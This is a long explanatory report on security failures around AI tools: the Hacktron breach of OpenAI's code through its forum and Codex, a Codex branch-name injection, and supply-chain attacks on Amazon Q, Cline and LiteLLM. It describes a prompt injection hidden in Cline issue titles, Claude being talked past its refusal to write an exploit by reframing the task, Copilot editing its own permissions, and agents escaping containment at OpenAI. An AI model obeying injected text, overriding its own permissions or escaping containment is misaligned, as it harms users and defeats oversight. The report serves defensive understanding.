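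Anyscale has since moved much closer to its critics' position. Its *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) acknowledged that open-source Ray had never enforced authentication on its dashboard, and announced that version 2.52.0 would offer it. The feature was off unless users enabled it, although the announcement called it "opt-out", and NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* lists that default as a separate vulnerability. Anyscale still wanted Ray kept inside a trusted network, but after CISA's warning, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) described isolation and authentication as complementary, and advised developers to use tokens even on their own machines.

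The default has changed in stages:

| Version of Ray | Authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None built in |
| 2.52.0 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 | On by default for clusters on the user's own machine, with some exceptions |
| 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

One of the exceptions in version 2.59 is that people who start a cluster by hand without having created a token only get a warning, and the cluster runs unprotected. According to Ray's documentation, the same command fails from version 2.61 unless the user has deliberately turned authentication off, so forgetting to create a token no longer leaves the cluster open to anybody.

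The new token brings Ray closer to OpenClaw's problem. Ray's *Token Authentication* describes a single fixed token for the dashboard and the control-plane services behind it. The token doesn't expire, and every machine and user of the cluster needs it. A colleague who only wants to check on a training run must hold a token that can also run code. Splitting it into narrower tokens would help less than in OpenClaw, because anyone with permission to submit jobs can already run programs on the cluster. Even so, a read-only token for people who only view the dashboard would leave fewer copies of the full token for an attacker to steal.

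### Old web errors and what agents add

Most of these faults are familiar from ordinary web software. Programmers have long known that a program shouldn't send a password to an unverified address, and that a server on a private network must still check which website a request comes from. Missing logins and unsafe defaults are at least as old, and the control panels of home routers have had similar weaknesses. A developer could have found and fixed every flaw described so far without knowing anything about language models.

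A stolen login can do more harm when the panel controls an agent, because the agent can act. A thief with the token for an ordinary chat account can read old conversations and use up the owner's allowance. With access to an agent's panel, the thief may also be able to open files, send messages from the accounts the agent uses and run commands. This danger isn't unique to agents, since Ray's dashboard also controls clusters of machines that will run whatever they are sent. But those clusters mostly belong to organisations with technical staff, whereas OpenClaw put a comparable panel on the personal computers of people who may never have administered a server.

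An agent could also attack from the inside, because unlike a thief it already has credentials, and text that it reads can influence how it uses them. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes a flaw, patched in August 2025, that let the coding assistant GitHub Copilot edit its own permission settings without the user's approval. Such an agent is in the same position as the thief with the pharmacy's token, which is one reason to keep the control plane separate from the agent's everyday work.

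An agent's output can also affect what the software around it does. In July 2026 OpenClaw's maintainers disclosed another case of the program sending the gateway's credentials to an address it had not properly checked. This time the address came from the model, according to GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026). The flaw was narrower than the one in January, because the address had to be on the user's own machine. But no one had to click a link, and a developer who had learned to distrust addresses from strangers might still have trusted one from the assistant.

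## How did outsiders reach OpenAI's private code through a chat account?

Three security researchers reached OpenAI's private code in July 2026 by taking over an employee's ChatGPT account. The account came with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had access to the company's GitHub repositories, so whoever controlled the account could tell Codex to work on the code in them. The researchers got into the account through OpenAI's help forum, a public website that runs on another company's software.

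*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) gives a timeline of what the three researchers did and when they reported it. The researchers, whose real names are Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, work for Hacktron, a start-up that sells security tools. Hacktron gains from the publicity, but OpenAI has confirmed the core of the story. It told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint carried, that the researchers had found one flaw in the forum's software and another in OpenAI's own systems, and that both were resolved.

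### Three boundaries between the public and the code

The researchers crossed three boundaries, and at each one a system trusted something it should have checked or limited.

| Boundary | What the system trusted | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's server | Image software that lacked an existing fix | Control of the forum and the sign-in tokens stored there |
| OpenAI's sign-in service | Tokens meant for the forum, which also worked on ChatGPT | The accounts of people who had logged in to the forum |
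| The private repository | Instructions given through an employee's Codex account | The ability to read code and propose changes |

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a discussion platform whose makers also host the site. When a user uploads a picture in certain formats, the server processes it with an open-source library called libheif. A flaw in libheif could let someone take control of the server by uploading a specially made picture. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the library's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse was still using a version without the fix. The researchers trace the missing fix to Debian, the Linux distribution that supplied the library.

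An intruder who controls a forum can ordinarily read private messages, impersonate members and deface pages. Control of this forum also exposed members' ChatGPT accounts, even though ChatGPT runs on separate machines owned by a different company, because OpenAI let people log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts (single sign-on). The researchers found members' authentication tokens on the forum's server, and those tokens also worked on ChatGPT.

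The pharmacy chain could make the same mistake. Suppose it hires a firm to run a message board, where staff log in with their work accounts. The firm only needs confirmation of who is logging in, such as Priya from the Leeds branch. If the chain's login service gives the board a token that also opens the stock system, an attacker who breaks into the board can use Priya's token to order stock in her name. The firm may not know that the token gives this access.

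OpenAI and the researchers have published little detail about the second flaw, which the researchers call a misconfiguration. The repair strongly suggests that the forum's sign-in tokens had too many permissions, since OpenAI said that it had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Members who had logged in to the forum could lose their accounts without clicking on anything. As Bradbury (2026) points out in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, the flaw potentially exposed many accounts because the forum is open to all of OpenAI's users.

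Some of those accounts belonged to OpenAI staff, and at least one was connected to the company's GitHub organisation. Codex already had permission to use the repository and took instructions from whoever was using the account, so the third step did not require the researchers to get past GitHub's login.

According to their post, the researchers targeted the forum because its sign-in might lead to other OpenAI services. Anyone could have had the same idea, because the "Sign in with OpenAI" option was on a public page. Mint reports that the researchers were surprised to find the tokens worked on ChatGPT, but their post suggests they were at least hoping for something like it.

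### What Claude did

The researchers got through the first boundary using a version of Anthropic's Claude that the company makes available to qualified security professionals. Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw in the image library but could not turn it into a reliable attack. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which could.

Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that Claude at first refused to write a full attack on a remote server. The researchers then gave it the task as an exercise against their own Discourse site, and it succeeded after four hours.

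Claude's part in the later steps seems to have been small. People uploaded the picture to OpenAI's forum and carried out the rest of the attack by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. Claude saved them time on some difficult programming, but the over-powerful tokens would have been just as useful to someone who broke into the forum without AI.

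### How fast was it?

The researchers say they went from their first finding to OpenAI's repository in less than 72 hours. They began examining the forum's image uploads on 23 July, and Claude had found a way to exploit the flaw by the next day, according to Mint. The attack on OpenAI's own forum and accounts took place on 25 July, a Saturday:

| Time on 25 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers gain control of the forum |
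| 08:00–10:00 | They send OpenAI their first report |
| 13:30–15:30 | They use an employee's account to open a pull request, then stop testing |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

The dates are consistent with the claim. Even if the researchers had started at midnight UTC on 23 July, they would have finished within 63 and a half hours. They spent most of that time on the forum. They then took between seven and a half and ten and a half hours to reach the repository, including the time they spent writing a report.

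But the 72 hours don't include the preparation. Hacktron had been studying AI companies for some months, and its researchers had looked for flaws in Discourse before. They already understood OpenAI's services well enough to guess that the forum was worth attacking. A team without this background would probably have needed longer.

The same caution applies to the cost. The model usage reportedly cost under $3,000, but that excludes the working time of three experienced people, so it is a poor guide to what the whole attack would have cost someone else.

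OpenAI fixed the sign-in flaw roughly 14 hours after the first report, which is quick for a change to a login system at a weekend. The flaw was still open for about seven hours after the researchers opened their pull request. Accounts differ on when Discourse made its repair. Discourse told the Wall Street Journal that it did so on 25 July, the day it heard of the problem, but rootxharsh and colleagues say that it replied on the 26th and had a fix ready on the 27th. The dates could both be right if Discourse protected the sites it hosts before it finished a version for everybody else.

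### What did the researchers prove?

The researchers proved that an outsider could open a pull request in OpenAI's main private repository. They told the employee's Codex to propose a change to a documentation file. The change added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (for "proof of concept") and linked to the X accounts of two researchers. Nobody at OpenAI accepted it, so no product or model was affected.

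This puts the case at read and propose on the six levels of access. The researchers did not try to merge anything, and it is unclear whether the employee's account could have done so. If they had tried, they would have had to get through any review that OpenAI requires before a merge. The pull request presumably looked like a colleague's work, which might have made a reviewer less suspicious of a subtler change.

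The repository is a *monorepo*, meaning that it holds the code for many projects. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that it contains the company's "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make its models faster and more efficient. They did not think it held the weights. A thief with a copy could have learned a lot about how OpenAI builds its models but, without the weights, could not have run one.

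A monorepo also makes a single stolen account more useful. Plumb explains that GitHub lets a company choose which repositories a program may read, but not which folders within one. If the code for a help page and the code for training a model share a repository, an agent that needs only the help page code can also read the training code.

Some claims about the case go further than the demonstration did. The researchers write that they compromised "multiple" employees' accounts, but the pull request shows the use of only one. They also say that they could in theory have reached Slack, a workplace messaging service, and email, because users can connect these to ChatGPT and Codex. Tom's Hardware instead states that the employee's account *was* linked to both. The campaign page for Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* lists a "dump" of OpenAI's private repositories among the things the image flaw "could have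 allowed". A reader skimming the list might think the researchers copied the code, but nobody says they did.

### How much of the code did they read?

The researchers say they used a harmless pull request as proof so that they would not have to look at anything sensitive. Press reports describe their restraint slightly differently. Tom's Hardware writes that they did not study or download the source code, and Plumb writes that they did not read it. Mint reports that they could read files in the repository through ChatGPT and stopped once they realised they could access sensitive data.

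OpenAI checked its GitHub records and found "limited reads" of metadata and code changes in private repositories. Metadata would include details such as file names, authors and dates. Code changes are more revealing because a record of a change normally shows the lines someone added or removed.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Codex would have had to find the repository, and probably open the documentation file, before proposing an edit. GitHub could record those steps as reads even if no human looked at the results. OpenAI's "code changes" might also include the researchers' own pull request. The claim that the researchers read no source code is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, so it is safer to conclude that they read little and meant to read little.

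OpenAI's records are better evidence on this point than the researchers' description of their intentions, although "limited" could mean anything from two files to several hundred. It is unclear from either account whether anyone else had used the same route before. A quieter intruder would have been difficult to find afterwards, because the records would have shown an employee's Codex account being used normally, to read the company's code.

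### Did the researchers have permission?

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report security flaws and sets rules on which systems they may attack. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 through its programme on 1 September. It wrote that the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side and that testing the forum "was explicitly excluded from our bug bounty program".

OpenAI had good reasons to exclude the forum. Discourse hosts it, and a company can't easily invite outsiders to break into a supplier's servers. The server also held the tokens of ordinary members, who had not agreed to take part in a test.

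Taking over the employee's account may also have been unnecessary. By the researchers' own timeline, they had already confirmed that the forum's flaw affected other OpenAI products when they sent their first report, several hours before the takeover. OpenAI could probably have worked out from that report that staff accounts were at risk and tested this itself.

One argument in the researchers' favour is that companies sometimes underrate a flaw whose consequences are only theoretical, and a pull request in the main repository is hard to dismiss. The researchers added the pull request to their report the same day, contacted people they knew at OpenAI, and ended their tests. They reported the forum's flaw to Discourse separately. Nothing in the public record suggests that they harmed anyone.

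The bounty exclusion discouraged honest researchers, but not criminals, from examining a server that held the means to enter employees' accounts. OpenAI could have checked for itself what a thief could do with the tokens it sent to Discourse, which would have reduced the danger without inviting anyone to attack the server.

### The confused deputy

Codex acted within its permissions. It had valid access to the repository and carried out a valid instruction from a logged-in account, but someone other than the employee gave the instruction. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when it is led to use its authority on behalf of someone who shouldn't have that authority.

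The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. A user without access to the folder asked the compiler to save some output and named the billing file as the destination. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

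Let $D$ be the set of actions that the deputy's own credentials permit, and $U(x)$ the set that person $x$ is allowed to take. A careful deputy carries out an action $a$ for $x$ only if both permit it:

$$a \in D \cap U(x)$$

Hardy's compiler checked only that $a \in D$. It would have refused to overwrite the bills if it had also checked the user's permissions.

This check would not have stopped the Hacktron researchers. They were outsiders, so for them $U(x)$ contained nothing in OpenAI's repository. But the stolen token identified them as the employee, so a deputy making the check would have looked up the employee's permissions and gone ahead. The case therefore fits the term "confused deputy" only loosely, because Hardy's compiler used the wrong permissions for a correctly identified user, whereas Codex was acting for someone misidentified as the employee.

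If the deputy uses the wrong permissions, its developers can make it check the permissions of the person asking. Against an impostor, they have to make the login harder to steal, or make sensitive actions require something that a thief with a token doesn't have. A company can also limit the damage by giving the agent fewer permissions than the employee. Plumb quotes Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for Pennsylvania's state government, who tells companies to start with the credential an agent uses rather than with the agent. Many agents inherit an employee's credentials, so $D$ is as large as $U(x)$ and an impostor gets everything the employee could reach.

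An agent also makes an impostor more efficient. Someone who breaks into a repository this large must first find the interesting parts. Codex can search the code and explain how it fits together, as it does for the company's engineers.

### A branch name that could expose a GitHub token

Seven months before the Hacktron case, researchers at Phantom Labs, part of the security company BeyondTrust, had found a different way to misuse Codex's permissions. In late December 2025, they told OpenAI about a flaw that could expose the tokens Codex uses on GitHub. They published their findings on 30 March 2026, after OpenAI had fixed the problem.

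When a user gives Codex a task, OpenAI's servers set up a sandbox called a container and copy the repository into it, using a short-lived GitHub token that gives them access on the user's behalf. The task also specifies a branch, which is a named parallel version of the code. People can give a branch almost any name, and Codex put that name into a set-up command without checking it properly. A branch name that contained a command could make the container run it and reveal the token.

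Codex treated branch names as harmless text, even though a stranger might have written them. An attacker with access to a shared repository could create a branch whose name contained a malicious command and wait for other people to use Codex on it. One branch could expose the tokens of several people on the same project, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). The researchers also found a way to hide the command on the user's screen. They could also reproduce the attack through Codex's command-line program and its add-ons for code editors, using credentials stored on the user's machine.

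This attack is much closer to Hardy's story than the Hacktron case is. The attacker might have permission to work on only one repository, while the victim's token might give access to many. Codex would then carry out the attacker's command with the victim's permissions. Companies that had given Codex access to many of their repositories faced the greatest risk.

The tokens expired quickly, which gave some protection, but not enough. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers automated the theft, and that an attacker might do the same to use a token before it expired. The published accounts describe tests by researchers, with no known victims. BeyondTrust sells products for managing this kind of access, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but OpenAI evidently thought the reported problems were serious enough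 to fix them all.

OpenAI changed Codex to check the text it receives more strictly and to prevent the system from mistaking part of a name for a command. It also made the token harder to get at inside the container, and reduced what the token can access and how long it lasts.

These repairs did not prevent the July break-in, and most could not have. They make it harder to extract a GitHub token from Codex, but the Hacktron researchers didn't need to extract one. As long as Codex followed their instructions, they could use its access. A narrower scope could have helped, but only if it had excluded the main repository or given Codex read-only access to it.

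### OpenAI's response

Besides fixing the sign-in tokens, OpenAI moved engineers to security work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the company had taken a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to do this, and that they had found and fixed a number of serious issues. The Wall Street Journal presents the work as a response to both the Hacktron report and an incident earlier in July, when AI agents broke out of containment at OpenAI and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

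OpenAI's own account, *Defense Factory*, places more emphasis on new AI models, which it says had made it possible to examine the company's systems more deeply. OpenAI therefore declared a "code red" and assigned more than 250 people to search over 100 parts of its services. They resolved 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI also gives totals for later weeks, but cautions that marking a finding as complete does not prove that anyone independently checked the repair. The totals also don't show how many of the flaws could have let an outsider reach private code.

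In November OpenAI raised its bounties. The highest reward is now nearly $172,000, for exceptional critical flaws, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. That is about 26 times what Hacktron received, though the same report would not necessarily earn the maximum now. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that rewards for critical flaws rose more than fourfold. Higher rewards give skilled people a better reason to report a flaw instead of selling it, but only for systems that the rules cover.

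OpenAI has begun to address that gap by giving selected firms permission in advance. It announced on 2 November that researchers from the company Cathedral would join its next round of internal testing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a partnership with Hacktron four days later. Hacktron's researchers will concentrate on the connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' services, the kind of link that had led them from the forum to the code. Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that they will also have broader access to OpenAI's advanced models through Daybreak Red, one of its security models.

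The arrangement lets people who know this weakness well look for others like it without breaking any rules. It also gives Hacktron a business relationship with the company whose weakness it exposed. The researchers published their account of the July break-in almost two months before OpenAI announced the partnership, but that relationship could influence Hacktron's later statements about OpenAI's security.

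## How does altered code get into an AI tool people already use?

Altered code usually reaches users as an ordinary update. An attacker inserts it into the developer's release pipeline or steals the pipeline's publishing token, and people install the result because it comes from their usual update source. The pull request that the Hacktron researchers opened at OpenAI could not affect a product until somebody merged it. Attackers have bypassed the merge step at several makers of AI tools, mostly without taking over an employee's account.

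### Why strangers can reach a release pipeline

The stages of a release pipeline run without anyone watching, and each relies on something that an attacker may be able to alter.

| Stage | What the pipeline does | What an attacker might alter |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Copies the code from the repository | The code itself, with permission to write to the repository |
| Build | Combines the code with packages that other people wrote | One of those packages |
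| Test | Runs the new version and scans it for flaws | The testing tools, or the machine they run on |
| Publish | Uploads the finished version to a registry | The finished version, with a stolen publishing token |

A registry is a public store of software packages, such as npm for the programming language JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Many companies' computers fetch new versions from a registry automatically, so a bad version can spread before anyone looks at it.

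Suppose the pharmacy chain publishes the source code of its chat app, and a stranger opens a pull request that claims to correct a spelling mistake. To save the reviewer time, the pipeline builds and tests the app with the change. This runs the stranger's code on the chain's machine before anyone has read it. If that machine also holds the token that publishes new versions, the stranger can copy the token. Even if the reviewer rejects the pull request an hour later, the stranger has already gone from the propose level to the release level, skipping merge, where a reviewer could have refused the change.

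Automatic tests let a small team handle contributions from hundreds of strangers, and a pipeline needs some kind of credential to publish. Both are sensible, but it is a mistake to let the same machine test contributions and publish.

### Amazon Q and a token that could write

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Many programmers use it through an extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. In July 2025, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension containing code that an outsider had written.

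AWS built the extension with CodeBuild, its own service for building and testing software. AWS (2025) explained in *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* that a pull request could make the service run a stranger's code, which could read the repository's access token from the build machine's memory. Somebody had used this technique to take the tokens for two of AWS's public repositories, including the extension's.

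The stolen build token had permission to change code, which the build did not need. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped". With it, the attacker could write directly to the repository, and the pipeline automatically included the new code in the next release.

The inserted commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025). They failed because the attacker had made a syntax error, a mistake in how the code was written. AWS concluded that the code had not changed any services or customers' systems.

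Accounts differ on whether the code ran. AWS wrote that it "was unsuccessful in executing", while Wiz's *CodeBreach* states that it ran on users' machines but failed. The entry in the public flaw catalogue, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, reconciles the two. The inserted code started when a user opened the extension. It then tried to call Amazon Q's command-line program, but the error made the call fail. AWS's claim that customers suffered no harm is consistent with this. However, no AWS control had stopped the code from reaching customers, who were safe only because of the attacker's careless error.

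AWS was slow to make this clear. In its first notice, as copied by thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS described an "attempted" code change and denied any effect on users. Two days later the company updated the notice, which now acknowledges that AWS distributed the malicious code. The notice doesn't give the number of people who installed version 1.84.0, so outsiders can't tell how much damage a more careful attacker would have done.

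AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the inserted code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew 1.84.0 and asked people who already had it to remove it, because their copies still contained the failed code. AWS told other CodeBuild customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, and to remove write permissions that a build doesn't need.

Wiz found the same kind of weakness in some other AWS repositories, where the rule deciding whose pull requests could start a build let in people it should have blocked. AWS (2026) fixed the rule, checked its logs and found that only the researchers had exploited the weakness.

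### CodeRabbit and a million repositories

The Amazon Q attacker gained control of two repositories, but a single mistake by a company that builds or reviews code for many customers can expose far more.

CodeRabbit sells an AI service that reads pull requests and comments on them. In August 2025 the security firm Kudelski Security disclosed that a specially prepared pull request could make CodeRabbit's server run the sender's code. The server held a credential with write access to about a million of its customers' repositories. CodeRabbit had fixed the flaw before the disclosure, and no victims are publicly known.

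A code review service needs permission to read code and leave comments. Permission to change code is useful if customers want the service to apply its own suggestions, but the machine that analyses strangers' pull requests doesn't need that permission for every customer at once. The service's credential was too broad, and an attacker could have used it to merge code into any repository whose owner allowed direct changes. Owners whose server required a second person's approval would have had some protection, unless they had exempted the service from the rule.

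### The agent that sorted Cline's messages

Strangers can alter a tool without submitting code if its pipeline contains an agent that follows written instructions. The makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, learned this in February 2026. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

Users of an open-source project report problems by opening *issues*, which are public messages on the project's GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, Cline set up a workflow (an automated task) in which Claude read each new issue and helped sort it. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine where the workflow ran. A stranger could therefore hide instructions in an issue's title and have Claude carry them out. This kind of attack is called a prompt injection. Rizwan compares this setup to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

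The workflow had permission to read the repository and edit issues, but not to change code. However, it shared temporary storage, called a cache, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. A stranger who controlled the first workflow could leave altered files in the cache, and the publishing workflow, which had access to Cline's publishing tokens, would later run them. Someone checking the agent's list of permissions would not have found this route, because the list covered only what the agent could do directly.

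The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't deal with it until Khan made it public 39 days later, on 9 February. The company then removed the workflow within half an hour and started to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. Staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list tokens of the exposed kind.

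On 17 February an unidentified person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It stayed available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Fewer people were probably affected, since one developer or automated system may download a package several times.

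The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose control panel could leak its token. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Rizwan calls the effect on users low, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the instruction did nothing else. That is fair, although people should not unknowingly install a program that can run commands on their computers. The token used to publish the release could also have been used to publish a password stealer.

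Cline's attacker released altered code without merging it into the company's repository. The company compared its published versions with its source code and found no unauthorised change in the repository. Its extensions for code editors were also unaffected. Permissions had failed in two ways: an agent that read strangers' messages could influence the publishing workflow, and a token that staff believed they had cancelled still worked.

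By publishing, Khan could have alerted attackers as well as the company. But the flaw had been open for 50 days by then, and Khan had found signs that somebody might already have broken into the nightly workflow. Cline would probably have prevented the February release if it had replied promptly to the January report and tested whether the old token still worked. It now runs that test whenever it replaces a credential, and it has stopped using AI to sort issues.

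### A security scanner and LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many companies through a single interface. Developers can also run it as a gateway that holds the API keys for those models and passes messages between them and the programs that use them. A machine with LiteLLM installed is therefore a good place for an attacker to look for valuable credentials.

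On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. The altered code searched a computer for passwords and keys, including those for cloud services and databases, and sent what it found to the attackers.

The attackers had started with Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM's pipeline used it to check each release. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used an Aqua service account, meant for a program rather than a person, to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also changed 75 of the 76 labels that people use to request a particular version of Trivy's add-on for GitHub. A developer who requested an old version by its label could have received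 the attackers' code instead.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe in *Security Townhall Updates* how a malicious version of the Trivy scanner exposed their publishing tokens. Their pipeline was set to download the newest version of Trivy. All the pipeline's steps ran in one shared environment, where the tokens were permanently stored, so the malicious scanner could read them. A scanner needs access to the code it checks, but not to tokens for publishing releases.

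The attackers apparently uploaded their altered versions directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's repository. As in the Cline attack, they released code without first merging it into the project's source. Anyone who reviewed the public source code that morning would have found nothing wrong with it.

Users who had *pinned* LiteLLM, meaning that their systems were set to install one exact version, were safe unless they chose to upgrade. LiteLLM's own ready-made gateway was also safe because the company had pinned the packages inside it. But a pinned program doesn't receive security fixes until somebody updates it, and a missing fix let the Hacktron researchers into OpenAI's forum. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait a while before adopting any new version of a package, which gives other people time to notice a bad one.

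The attackers' programming error helped expose them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts that the malicious code kept starting new copies of itself on one user's machine until the memory ran out. The user, McMahon, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings. Without the error, the code might have stayed on PyPI for much longer.

### How many organisations did the March release expose?

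Forty minutes sounds short, but a popular package spreads quickly. The security firm Socket put LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week in October 2026. If the rate was similar in March, then the number of downloads in 40 minutes would be about

$$\frac{23{,}000{,}000}{7 \times 24 \times 60} \times 40 \approx 91{,}000$$

Some of those downloads would have been of older, pinned versions. By comparison, Cline's altered tool had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours.

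Another security firm, CloudSEK, estimated in August that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. The pipeline count is almost five times the rough figure for downloads, but the two might still be compatible, because a company can download a package once and pass it to many of its machines. CloudSEK describes its numbers as reconstructed exposure that needs independent checking, SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* reports. CloudSEK names large companies such as Nvidia and Samsung but stresses that being listed doesn't prove that anyone broke in.

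The number of organisations is somewhat better supported, because another firm, Hudson Rock, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. It is unclear how many of the stolen credentials still worked when someone tried them.

### From LiteLLM to Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

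The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to come from Mercor's Slack messages and from recordings of contractors' conversations with its AI systems. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the data covered customers' secret AI projects.

The altered package could plausibly have led to the data theft, but the link is unproven. Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack affected it, but its spokesperson declined to say whether the incident was connected to the gang's claims or whether anyone had taken customers' data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Researchers at Wiz believe that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, so one group may have collected the credentials and the other used them. The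 gang could also have got in some other way, since it has long specialised in tricking employees out of their passwords.

If the claims are true, the intruders gained read access, and the most damaging information concerned companies they had not attacked. An AI developer that never used LiteLLM could still have lost details of its projects through a supplier that did. Details exposed this way reportedly helped outsiders guess the address of Claude Mythos Preview a few weeks later. Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage.

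### Three accounts and a second LiteLLM release

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia describes security scans that run in an isolated environment and a separate repository for publishing releases. The company also stopped storing permanent PyPI tokens, so a malicious scanner would no longer find one to steal.

On 21 October 2026 attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0, this time through the new pipeline. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges in *What we are changing after October 21* that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the release. Because the signature was genuine, users could not have detected the problem by checking it. The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the malicious version of the ready-made gateway was available for about two and a half hours. The company says customers who used its private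 enterprise release were not affected.

*LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the attackers used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. They used the first account to change the pipeline and start the release, the second to approve it, and the third to delete records of their actions. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that stolen GitHub tokens let the attackers both submit and approve the malicious packages.

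A rule requiring a second approval depends on the two accounts belonging to different people. LiteLLM had this rule, and the attackers satisfied it. The permission that failed let anyone with a copy of an ordinary engineer's token approve a release without further proof of identity. The attack again reached release, but it resembles the Hacktron case more than the March one because the intruders acted as employees.

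LiteLLM at first believed that the attackers had found the tokens in the logs of its internal gateway, which was exposed to the public internet. It also said at the time that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in the data that passed through the gateway, where it could be logged. When the company published a full analysis on 23 October, it warned that parts of its earlier statements had been inaccurate or incomplete. This explanation is therefore less certain than the use of the three accounts.

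About four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines, researchers at Wiz saw the attackers test stolen AWS credentials and check whether these gave access to AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Criminals can use such access to run models at somebody else's expense, as the Storm-2139 group allegedly did with Azure keys. The malicious code had also looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

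### Did any of these attacks alter a model?

None of the attackers is known to have changed a model's weights. They altered software that people use with a model, such as an extension, a command-line tool or a package that carries messages. The models stayed on their providers' machines, where a new version of that software can't overwrite them.

The same was true when attackers published a malicious version of a package from Mistral, a French AI developer, in May 2026. LiteLLM told its users they were safe because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and doesn't use the package. The service and its models were evidently still usable, and only programs that loaded the malicious package were in danger.

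The distinction affects who is at risk and what the developer has to repair:

| | Altered tool | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The right to publish the tool | Access to the weights or to a training run |
| Who is affected | People who installed that version | Everyone who uses that copy of the model |
| Does another client avoid the problem? | Yes | No |
| Main repair | Withdraw the version and replace any stolen credentials | Go back to an earlier copy of the weights, or train again |

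An altered tool can make a sound model behave badly, because the tool often supplies the system prompt and decides which commands an agent may run without asking. The code inserted into Amazon Q was designed to call the assistant's own command-line program, so the attacker seems to have wanted the assistant to do the deleting. A malicious gateway could do even more, by rewriting a user's question before the model receives it or rewriting the answer on the way back. A user who saw strange replies might reasonably blame the model. The LiteLLM attackers could have done this, but the published analyses describe theft of credentials and a way to run further code, with no sign of rewritten messages.

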